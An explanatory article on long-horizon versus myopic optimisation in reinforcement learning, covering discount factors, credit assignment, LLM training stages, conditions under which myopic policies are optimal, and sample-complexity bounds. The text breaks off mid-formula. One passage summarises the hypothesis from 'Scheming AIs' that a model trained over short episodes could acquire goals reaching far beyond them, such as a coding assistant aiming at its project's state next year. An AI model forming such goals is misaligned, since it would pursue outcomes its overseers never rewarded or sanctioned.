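# When AI systems need long-horizon planning and when short-horizon optimisation is enough

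## What "long-horizon" and "myopic" mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions, giving it numerical scores and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The horizon is how far into the future results count when the system chooses, or learns to choose, an action. Developers can reinforce each action only by what follows immediately or within a few steps, which researchers call myopic optimisation, or by results that arrive many steps later, which is long-horizon optimisation.

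For language models the choice is fairly new. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from models tuned to give one good reply towards agents, which search, run programs and edit files over many turns before anyone judges the outcome. Cursor, the code editor company, built one such agent, Composer 2, to take a request such as a bug report, work through a project's files and return a fix. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how it was trained.

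### Rewards, returns and discounting

A state is the situation in which the system has to choose an action. For a coding assistant, it consists of the current files and everything that has happened in the session. An action is what the assistant does next, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. A reward is the number that the training procedure assigns to an action, and it may be zero for most actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a start state to success, failure or time-out. A rollout is the record of an episode, which developers use as training data.

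Training pushes up the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually weighted down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the training is completely myopic. At $\gamma = 1$ every reward up to the end of the episode counts in full, which works as long as episodes end. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore also favours reaching the same reward in fewer steps.

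The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is 100, so the discounted future has the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps, and people say that the system optimises over roughly 100 steps. The weights shrink gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight, and the first 100 steps hold about 63% of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an exact version, the effective horizon, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 299 steps to cover all but 5% of the weight and 459 to cover all but 1%.

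A hundred steps take ten seconds for a controller that acts every tenth of a second, but a working day for an agent that runs a five-minute test at each step. With language models, developers can also choose what counts as a step. They can treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, or each turn, meaning one complete output before the model receives a response from a user or tool. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes both options. A thousand-token reply counts as a thousand decisions if the unit is the token, but as one if it is the turn. Turns are the better unit for most questions about foresight, because the world outside the model changes only between turns.

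### Bandits and full reinforcement learning

The shortest-horizon problem is the contextual bandit. The system sees a situation, picks an action, collects a reward and then meets a new situation that its choice did not affect. In online advertising, the usual example, the situation is the web page a visitor is looking at, the action is the advert to show, and the reward is a click. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) treats the bandit as a decision process with a horizon of one, where picking the action with the best immediate reward is enough once the rewards are known. While click rates are still uncertain, showing an untried advert can lose a click now but improve later choices. A real advert may well also affect whether the visitor returns, so modelling the system as a bandit is a simplification.

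Full reinforcement learning drops that simplification. Actions change later states, and so they also change which rewards the system can still reach. For example, an assistant that rewrites a shared function in its second step changes the problem it will face in its fortieth.

A value function estimates the return still to come from a given state, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, a state's value should equal the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. A learning algorithm can use any mismatch between the two sides to correct its estimate, one step at a time. Suppose a coding assistant receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a state is then the probability of eventual success. If reproducing the bug raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, that step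 can be credited with the increase long before the tests run. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes values as a way to turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. With accurate values, a system can act well for the long run by comparing only its possible next states.

Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, a problem that Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small maze in which the system makes several choices but the first one alone settles whether it reaches the reward. Discovering this requires comparing many runs, because in a single successful run every choice came before the reward. In a coding session of 200 steps with a single score at the end, the twelfth step might be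 the decisive one, while many of the others did nothing or even did harm that was later repaired. This problem accounts for much of the difficulty of training over long horizons. Myopic training spares the algorithm from having to solve it, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that the person giving feedback then has to judge what each step is worth.

### Four things called a horizon

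"Long-horizon" can describe a task, a training method, a way of computing or a goal, and writers often slide from one to another.

| Term | What it measures | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | The number of sequential decisions a task requires from start to finish | The task |
| Training horizon | How many steps of later reward count when training reinforces an action | The training objective |
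| Look-ahead | How far into the future the system's own computation considers consequences when it acts | The trained system |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the outcomes lie that the system's behaviour is directed at | The trained system |

Composer 2 has a long horizon in at least the first two rows. A hard request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the final reward reinforces every token the model produced along the way. With small changes to the design, the horizon could be long in one row and short in another.

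Suppose Cursor had employed a reviewer to grade each tool call as it happened, and had reinforced each call using only its own grade. The task would still need hundreds of decisions, but the training horizon would be one call. The assistant might nevertheless learn to act with foresight if the reviewer gave high grades to calls that looked useful for later. *MONA* (2025), which proposes this sort of training, explains that a myopically optimised agent can learn non-myopic behaviour when the reward for a step reflects what the step is expected to lead to. Non-myopic behaviour can also arise unplanned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that if a recommender system optimises one recommendation at a time and its engineers keep retraining it, the system in effect optimises over the longest horizon in its metrics. If the metric is watch time over a whole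 session, that horizon is the whole session.

A long training horizon does not guarantee long look-ahead either. An assistant reinforced by test results may learn to reproduce a bug before changing the code. This habit helps a hundred calls later, but the assistant's computation need not represent that benefit. Engineers can also limit look-ahead by design. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead each time. A coding assistant built this way could work through a 300-step job while considering at most the next two commands at any point.

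The goal horizon is the hardest of the four to observe. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, since that goal might also score well within the ten minutes. Similarly, a coding assistant whose episodes all end when the tests run could end up aiming at the state of the project next year, even though it was never rewarded for anything that far ahead. Conversely, an assistant trained on results 300 calls away might learn only to clear whatever error is on the screen, if clearing errors one by one was usually enough to pass. These arguments concern what training permits and do not establish how often it happens.

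METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses "time horizon" in another sense, to mean the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. Length here is the time a skilled human would need for the task. This measures ability, so a model could reach a METR time horizon of several hours with either a long or a short training horizon.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes long-horizon tasks from long context and long-term memory. Long context is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory is whether information stays available at later steps or in later sessions. Any of the three can occur without the others. A program that stores a user's preferences between brief, unrelated chats has long-term memory but no long task. Composer 2 handles long sessions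 without relying on a huge context. When a session outgrows its window, the model writes a summary and continues from that, and it does this several times on hard problems.

### The training horizon at each stage of a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and the training horizon differs between them. In pre-training, the first stage, the model reads existing text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. The training horizon is one token. Because the text is fixed, a bad guess does not change what the model reads next, so the problem has the structure of a bandit. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to demonstrations of good behaviour, which can be very long. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes fine-tuning on records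 of agents at work. The records include the agents' mistakes, but the model is not trained to imitate them. Such a demonstration may have a task horizon of hundreds of steps, but the model still learns it one token at a time.

In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of several replies is best, and training favours the kind of reply they prefer. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a decision process with a single step, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one reply before the episode ends. The training horizon is therefore one turn, and the reward excludes anything the user would have said next. If the reply is a clarifying question, its reward depends only on how the judge rates the question, even if asking it would have led to a better answer later.

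Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correctness rather than a judge's preferences. GLM-5's developers used problems in mathematics, science and programming, sampled 32 attempts at each, and marked every attempt right or wrong. An attempt's mark, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and the same number applies to all its tokens. The training horizon is usually still one turn, but it covers all the tokens of reasoning that led to the answer, so the first line of a proof is credited according to whether the final answer is right. This stage overlaps with the next because some of the problems require the model to use external tools.

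The training horizon becomes long on either count with multi-turn tool use. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage as an extension from scoring single responses to interacting with an environment over many steps, with rewards based on the final state of the work. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports a typical case. An agent received a real bug report, searched and edited the code over many turns, and earned a single pass-or-fail reward from hidden tests. Over 60 training steps, its success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43, and its average output grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens as it learned to investigate more before editing. A distant reward can teach this kind of preparation, but the results don't show how much of it a shorter training horizon would also have taught.

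Composer 2 is trained over horizons longer than its context window. Cursor treats a chain of segments joined by summaries as one rollout and applies the final reward to all of it, so training also reinforces summaries that kept the important information and discourages those that lost it. Cursor uses a penalty that rises with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, rather than discounting, to keep the model from taking longer than necessary.

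The training horizon can shrink as well as grow from one stage to the next. After its training on coding and search tasks, GLM-5 went through another round of reinforcement learning on the quality of its replies in writing, translation and conversation. In the final stage, earlier versions of the model served as teachers, and the training signal at each token was the gap between the teacher's probability for that token and the model's own. This stage returned to a horizon of one token to restore skills that the model had learned over longer horizons. A finished model has therefore been trained over several horizons, and a claim that it "was trained long-horizon" needs to specify the stage.

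### The order of the decision

The choice of training horizon depends first on whether the task rewards foresight. If actions don't affect later states, as in a true bandit problem, a longer horizon has no benefit. If foresight does help, the choice also depends on how much data and computing power long-horizon training would need, and how hard it would be to tell which actions led to the outcome. Developers can reduce these demands by supplying rewards along the way, learning value functions, or having a judge look ahead on the system's behalf. They can decide whether the system needs long-horizon training only after considering these options. Short-horizon training may already have produced enough look-ahead for the task, or the gain from long-horizon training may be too small to justify the remaining demands.

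## Does the task reward looking ahead?

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each state, and a myopic policy always picks the action that earns the most at the current step. A task rewards looking ahead if some other policy would earn a higher return. A developer can check this without working out the best policy, by replacing the myopic choice in one state with a different action and letting the system return to myopic choices from the next step on. The myopic policy is optimal if and only if no such change raises the return in any state. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) proves this one-step deviation principle for a device that chooses which radio channels to sense. The principle also holds for any task with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1.

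The check has to cover states that the myopic system would never reach by itself. Suppose a project takes two payments of 5 and then brings in 20. If the system makes the first payment and then returns to myopic choices, it never makes the second, so deviating at the start only loses 5. But once the project is half paid, one more payment of 5 brings in 20, so checking that state shows that the myopic policy can be improved.

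For a coding assistant, a developer can approximate the test by splitting recorded sessions into two copies at some step. One copy takes the action that looks best in the short term, the other takes an alternative, and both run to the end. Recordings mostly contain states that the current system reaches, so the developer should also start some runs from prepared states, such as a project with a half-written test suite.

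### What makes a myopic policy lose

The usual reasons why a deviation pays are delayed costs, investments, irreversible actions, the need for information and shared budgets.

Planning one period at a time can underestimate the cost of an action when some of that cost comes later. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compares computer models that plan a power system up to 2050. Some minimise cost over the whole period, while others optimise each period separately. When the carbon price rose slowly, a period-by-period model still met 10–20% of energy demand with coal from 2035 onward. A plausible reason is that a coal plant can be economical at the current carbon price but not at the price twenty years later, and only a model that includes the whole price path can account for this. Under the standard and higher carbon prices, the two kinds of model behaved much alike, so the value of foresight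 can depend on a single number in the task.

An investment has the opposite pattern, with the loss first and the benefit later. In Factorio, a computer game about building factories, a player who spends time and materials on new technology produces less at first but can build better machines later. *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025) used the game to test language models and found that the more capable models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, invested heavily in technology. Those models were also better at other things, so the comparison doesn't show how much foresight contributed.

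A short-sighted choice does more harm when the system cannot go back and choose again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answer questions by following links through a graph of facts that always contained a path to the answer. Some first links were traps that scored well immediately but led to poor regions of the graph. An agent that greedily followed the best-scoring link at each step often took the trap, as did an agent that kept several high-scoring partial paths open. An agent that simulated what came after each link took it much less often. All three agents did equally well when the experimenters forced the right first link, and all three failed when the trap was forced, so the first decision accounted for most of the difference between them. Because the experiment made the agents choose by step scores, it shows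 how much greedy choices hurt performance but not how often a model trained on final outcomes would make them.

Gathering information usually isn't rewarded by itself, and its benefit comes from better actions later. *CollabLLM* (2025) trains a conversational assistant by simulating how the conversation might continue after a reply, then scoring the reply by how well the whole conversation meets the user's goal. A question that delays the answer by one turn can then score higher than an immediate guess, if the simulated user's reply leads to a better result.

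A shared budget links decisions that otherwise look independent. When a software team assigns a routine bug to its best developer today, that developer has fewer hours for a difficult bug tomorrow. *ADPTriage* (2022) compares a myopic way of assigning bugs with one that estimates future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second method had lower costs than the myopic one, but with 0.9 its costs were higher. This may be because a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of only about ten steps, too short to reach the point where saved hours mattered, or because the method's cost estimates were poor.

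Ignoring such links can lose almost all of the reward. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) models an entrepreneur who chooses among several activities to reach a milestone that carries a reward. The myopic policy, which always uses the most cost-effective activity, loses nearly the entire reward in some scenarios compared with the best policy. In the paper's numerical example, the best policy switches between three activities as the firm's position changes.

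### A worked investment

Suppose a system can pay 5 today and gain 1 a day for the next 20 days. The full return is 20 − 5 = +15, so it should invest. Whether it does depends on how it counts the future. A window of $N$ days, today included, contains the payment and $N-1$ of the gains. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of investing is

$$-5 + \sum_{t=1}^{20}\gamma^t = -5 + \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^{20})}{1-\gamma}.$$

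| How the system counts the future | Value of investing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Today only | −5 | Reject |
| Window of 6 days | 0 | No reason to invest |
| Window of 7 days | +1 | Invest |
| Discount factor 0.8 | about −1.05 | Reject |
| Discount factor 0.9 | about +2.9 | Invest |
| All 21 days, undiscounted | +15 | Invest |

The break-even discount factor is about 0.84. By the $1/(1-\gamma)$ rule, this corresponds to roughly six steps, which agrees with the window calculation. The horizon only needs to reach the point where the gains equal the investment. The remaining two weeks of gains make the investment better but don't change the decision.

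Now suppose the developer credits the whole 20 days' gain when the system invests. The reward for investing becomes −5 + 20 = +15, against 0 for doing nothing, so a system with $\gamma = 0$ invests. Its training horizon is still a single step. It doesn't need to look ahead because whoever set the reward already knew the gains would come. If the system also counts later rewards, the developer must stop rewarding the daily gains as they arrive, or training will count them twice.

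An accurate value function does the same job in tasks that are too complicated to work out by hand. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that choosing the action with the highest value at each step is optimal if the values are based on acting optimally afterwards.

The estimated value of looking ahead depends on what the developer assumes the system will do later. In an example from *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), a system can take a reward of 10 once, which ends the task, or collect 9 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Collecting 9 forever is worth 90. But suppose the developer estimates values from a system that has so far earned nothing. The state after collecting 9 then appears worthless, so the improved system takes the 10. A second round of improvement would correct the mistake, because that state is now worth at least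 10, which makes collecting 9 first worth at least 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The investment avoids this problem because the 20 days of gains arrive whatever the system does afterwards.

### When the next step is enough

In a contextual bandit, each action affects only its immediate reward, so a myopic policy is optimal once the system knows the rewards. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) use action variation to measure how far a task is from this case. For any two actions in the same state, they sum the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible next state. The action variation is the largest such sum in the task. It ranges from 0, where actions never influence the next state, to 2, where some pair of actions in the same state leads to entirely different next states. At 0, a developer can treat the task as a contextual bandit and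 train with $\gamma = 0$.

Inventory management shows that a myopic policy can also be optimal when actions do change later states. Ignall and Veinott (1969), in *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products*, define a myopic ordering policy as one that minimises expected cost in the current period alone. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* explains that the policy values unsold stock at its full purchase price. If a shop pays 2 for an item and doesn't sell it today, the shop avoids paying 2 for another tomorrow. Nothing else about the future matters, as long as the shop will want at least that much stock tomorrow. Rising demand ensures that it will, so the myopic policy is then optimal. Christmas trees left unsold on 26 December don't save the shop from buying more the next day, so a policy that values them at the purchase price orders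 too many.

Arthur Veinott had studied a broader version, with several products, changing demand and delivery delays, in *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* (1965). He gave conditions under which the best policy tops up stock to a set level in each period, and under which those levels are easy to calculate. He later reported in *A Correction for “Optimal Policy for a Multiproduct Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem”* that two of the theorems were false as stated and needed a stronger assumption.

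Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, found conditions of this kind for decision problems in general. The reward must split into one part that depends on the state and another that depends on the action, $L(s) + K(a)$. The probabilities of the next state must depend on the action and not on the state in which the system took it. Each action therefore determines the chances of earning the next state's $L$, and one can credit that part to the action straight away:

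$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,[L(s_t)+K(a_t)] = L(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\big[K(a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s_{t+1})\mid a_t]\big].$$

Every bracket on the right depends on a single action, so the system can solve the same one-period problem at each step. Sobel also requires the best action to remain available in whatever state it leads to, so that it can be repeated forever. The shop fits this pattern if the action is the stock level after ordering, because the next day's opening stock then depends on that level and on demand, whatever the shop held before. The action can't be repeated when the shop wants to hold 50 items and already has 60. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* gives a counterexample showing that even these conditions are slightly too weak, and supplies stronger assumptions that make the myopic policy optimal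 from every starting state.

In this literature, "myopic" covers more than $\gamma = 0$, because the one-period problem already includes the value of what the action leaves for the next period. Anyone applying Sobel's result to a trained system has to include that value in the reward.

In some tasks, the action with the highest immediate reward also leaves the system best placed for later. *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026) analyses a programme that builds renewable capacity up to a target and counts the capacity it adds in each period. Building as much as possible at every step reaches each intermediate level at least as early as any other plan, so holding back brings no later gain to offset the slower start. The argument would fail if fast building made later construction more expensive.

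### Diminishing returns

A myopic policy can also come with a guarantee of being reasonably close to optimal. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, consider a system that picks items one at a time and learns something about each after picking it. In one of their examples, the system places sensors that may turn out not to work, and it wants the working sensors to cover as much area as possible. Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected gain from picking item $e$ after observations $\psi$. The problem is adaptive submodular if

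$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the observations in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, the expected gain from an item never grows as the system picks and observes other items. A new sensor adds less when working sensors already cover much of the area. If no pick ever has a negative expected gain, a greedy policy with $k$ picks achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with $k$ picks.

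To see why, suppose the best policy reaches a value of 100 in ten picks. With diminishing returns, at least one pick must be worth a tenth of that or more at the start, because otherwise ten picks could not add up to 100. By the same argument, each greedy pick closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap between the greedy policy's value and 100. After ten picks, at most $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the gap remains. With $k$ picks the limit is $(1-1/k)^k$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as $k$ grows. Extra picks shrink the gap further, and a greedy policy with $2k$ picks reaches at least 86% of the value of the best policy with $k$ picks.

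The guarantee depends on items not being worth more together than separately. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems in which the states of a group of items jointly encode where a treasure lies. No single item is worth much, so the greedy policy has no reason to start with the right group. The result also doesn't directly cover picks that change the state of the world. For a coding assistant, this makes reading files a better candidate for greedy selection than editing them.

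Diminishing returns also reduce the foresight needed to gather information. For a doctor choosing tests to identify a disease, Golovin and Krause measure progress by the total probability of the diseases that the results have ruled out. This measure is adaptive submodular, so always choosing the test with the most expected progress is near-optimal. A developer who rewards this progress can train a system to choose tests greedily. If the developer rewards only the cure, the system's horizon has to extend from the test to the treatment.

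### Choosing a horizon

When a task rewards foresight, the simplest way to choose a planning window is to lengthen it until the results stop improving. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) applies this method to a battery that buys and sells electricity. With perfect forecasts, profit rises with the length of the window and then levels off at what the paper calls the effective planning horizon. Looking further ahead adds computation but no profit. For the investment decision, the effective horizon is seven days, because every longer window leads to the same decision.

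A stricter test is whether anything beyond the window could change what the system does now. *How long is long enough?* (2024), also about energy storage, calls a window a forecast horizon if the decisions for the current period stay optimal whatever happens to prices after the window ends. In the investment example, a seven-day window passes only if the daily gain can never turn negative. If the asset might bring heavy losses in the third week, the window has to be long enough to include them. This test suits tasks where a late surprise can cause large losses.

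Discount factors have a similar threshold. Lefebvre and Durand use the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising the discount factor further does not improve the policy. It exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. For the investment, it is the break-even value of about 0.84. In most real tasks nobody knows it in advance, so a developer has to try several discount factors and compare the resulting policies on the full return. The bug-assignment result is a reason to include some high values, because a developer who had stopped at 0.9 would have concluded that foresight did not help.

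There is also a mathematical limit on how much a shorter horizon can cost. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, derive it for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor by which the developer finally judges the system, and $\gamma'$ the lower one with which the system plans. If the system's model of the task is accurate, the loss is at most

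$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}\,R_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma'}\right)R_{\max}.$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the two horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. With the lower discount factor, the system can undervalue a policy by at most this amount, and it never overvalues one. The policy that looks best at $\gamma'$ is therefore worse than the truly best policy by at most the same amount.

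The bound is safe but very loose. When the discount factor is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 100 − 10 = 90 times the maximum reward, out of a largest possible return of 100 times the maximum reward. Even when the discount factor is lowered only to 0.985, the bound allows a loss of a third of that return.

The bound can be compared with an actual loss by adding a steady income of 5 a day to the investment example, so that no reward is negative and the largest is 6. Evaluated with a discount factor of 0.99, the income alone is worth 500 and the investment adds about 13. A system that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 still invests and loses nothing, although the bound is 540. A system that plans with 0.8 rejects the investment and loses about 13, while the bound is 570.

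The looseness comes from what the formula leaves out. It contains nothing about whether actions affect later states, so for a contextual bandit it allows a loss of 99 maximum rewards at $\gamma' = 0$, where the true loss is zero. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, include such properties. One of their bounds, as Lefebvre and Durand restate it, has the form

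$$\frac{(\delta/2)\,\kappa\,(\gamma-\gamma')}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta/2)\big)},$$

where $\delta$ is the action variation and $\kappa$ is the largest difference in value between two states for a system that plans with $\gamma'$. The bound is zero if actions don't affect later states, or if all states are equally good. Suppose that a change of action shifts at most 10% of the probability between next states, so $\delta/2 = 0.1$, and that the best and worst states differ by one maximum reward. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 then costs at most about 8 maximum rewards instead of 90. When both $\delta$ and $\kappa$ take their largest possible values, the formula reduces to the simple bound, which therefore describes the worst kind of task. A developer will rarely know $\delta$ and $\kappa$ exactly but can often tell whether they are small.

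### When the model of the world is inaccurate

In the cases so far, a longer horizon has required more computation but has never made the best decision worse. This changes when the system plans with a model estimated from limited data. Jiang and colleagues (2015) show that a shorter horizon can then produce a better policy, even if the developer judges it over the long horizon and computation is unlimited.

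The reason is overfitting. A planner searches for the policy that does best in the estimated model, and some policies do well there only because of errors in the estimates. Suppose the system knows the rewards and has to estimate how actions change the state. At $\gamma' = 0$ the planner ignores those estimates, and only one policy can come out best, barring ties. As $\gamma'$ rises, more policies can come out best under some set of estimates, so there are more ways for errors to make a bad policy look best. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of policies that can come out best never falls as $\gamma'$ rises, and that it eventually reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. With two actions and ten states, this is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

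Their full bound on the loss adds a second term to the one above. This term shrinks as the data grow and rises with $\gamma'$ at least as fast as $1/(1-\gamma')^2$. Raising $\gamma'$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second term by at least 100, while the first falls from 90 times the maximum reward to zero. The best $\gamma'$ usually lies somewhere in between, and the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

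Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions, judging every policy at a discount factor of 0.99. When they planned with models estimated from 5 to 50 short runs, the best planning discount factor was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the number of runs. They found a similar pattern in a larger problem where a simulated rover collects rock samples. The planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

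A practical way to choose $\gamma'$ is to split the data, plan with each candidate discount factor on one part, and measure the resulting policies in a model estimated from the other part, always using the true discount factor to measure them. In the paper's experiments, this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. The method is biased when data are scarce, because a model built from a few observations looks less random than the real task and can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

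A system may also have trouble seeing its current state. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, some with shorter horizons did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. In 10,000 small random tasks, they also merged states so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, since an agent has less reason to steer towards a good state if it can't recognise one. When all states looked the same, the myopic policy was optimal.

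These results concern errors that better data or sensors can reduce, so they don't show that the distant future is too unpredictable for planning to help. When planning over a longer horizon fails, a developer should therefore test a better model before concluding that the task doesn't need foresight.

### Replanning at every step

Receding-horizon control limits the damage from an inaccurate model. The system plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, then observes the new state and plans again. Prediction errors can build up within a plan, but each new plan starts from what actually happened. Wang and colleagues use the same scheme in FLARE, their planning method for language model agents, which simulates the consequences of possible actions, commits to one and replans.

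*HaM-World* (2026) measures how far ahead such a planner should look. Its system learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and normally plans six steps ahead in simulated control tasks. Across the four tasks compared, the best planning horizon ranged from 6 to 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead took about three to five times as much computation as planning six. Performance was better than at six steps on one task, but 9% to 86% worse on the others. The longer plans accounted for more consequences but relied on predictions with more accumulated error.

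Replanning does not fix a window that is too short. In the investment example, a planner with a six-day window calculates no net gain from investing today. If the same offer is open tomorrow, it will decline again, and it can keep declining forever. The usual remedy is to add an estimated value for the state at the end of the window. With a three-day window, the planner counts −5 + 1 + 1 and adds 18 for the gains still to come, which restores the full +15. The planner then works out the next few steps in detail, where its model is most accurate, and uses the value estimate for the rest, so the quality of its decision depends on both.

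The window can also vary from state to state, since a model may be reliable only in familiar situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains a system to estimate how much model error will accumulate around each state and shortens the planning horizon where the estimate is high. In its experiments, the system learned significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

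A developer choosing between world models should compare them by how well the system plans with them. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model on a simulated navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for reaching distant goals. This may be because that version led the planner to commit to extreme movements, which the planner's objective did not penalise until the end of the plan. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the effect of context from that of accuracy.

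## How training cost grows with the horizon

A longer training horizon may require the system to attempt the task more times before it learns which actions helped. The number of attempts depends heavily on the task and on how well the system can already do it. Longer attempts also almost always take more computing power and time.

### The worst case

Suppose a combination lock gives no sign of progress until someone has entered the whole combination. With $A$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ sequences, and only one earns a reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that in such a task a learner may have to try about half the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one. With two actions, that is 512 episodes for 10 steps and 524,288 for 20, so ten extra steps multiply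 the number of episodes by about a thousand.

A learner can avoid this growth if it can observe its progress, even if that progress earns no extra reward. Suppose the lock clicks forward after each correct action and jams for the rest of the episode after a wrong one. A learner that keeps a record will jam a 20-step lock at most 20 times, because one failure at a position reveals the right action there. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a general limit for deterministic tasks, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. R-MAX, an algorithm that seeks out untried actions, needs at most about $S \times A \times T$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. The lock has 20 positions and a jammed state, so the limit is 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps, or 42 episodes. A learner that acts at random until it receives a reward gets no benefit from the clicks and opens the lock in about one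 episode in a million.

### Do more steps require more episodes?

By 2018 theorists had proved many bounds on how much data reinforcement learning needs, and these bounds barely depended on the horizon. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal pointed out in *Open Problem* (2018) that this conflicted with the common view that long horizons are very hard, and asked whether the usual assumptions had hidden the difficulty.

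One such assumption was that no step of a $T$-step episode earns more than $1/T$. In a coding session of 1,000 steps, this rules out a single reward of 1 for passing the tests. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward of an episode to 1, which allows a fairer comparison between short and long tasks. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow as some power of the horizon, even with a fixed number of states and actions.

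Wang, Du and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) summarises their proof, which uses each recorded episode to judge many policies at once. An episode shows what certain actions do in certain states, which helps predict how other policies would perform. The number of episodes needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared. Longer tasks need a finer grid of candidate policies, because small errors add up over more steps, but the extra policies raise the number of episodes only logarithmically. Overall, the upper limit on the number of episodes rises with the cube of $\log T$, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies it by eight.

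Li and colleagues then removed the logarithm. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

$$(SA)^{O(S)} \cdot \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^5}$$

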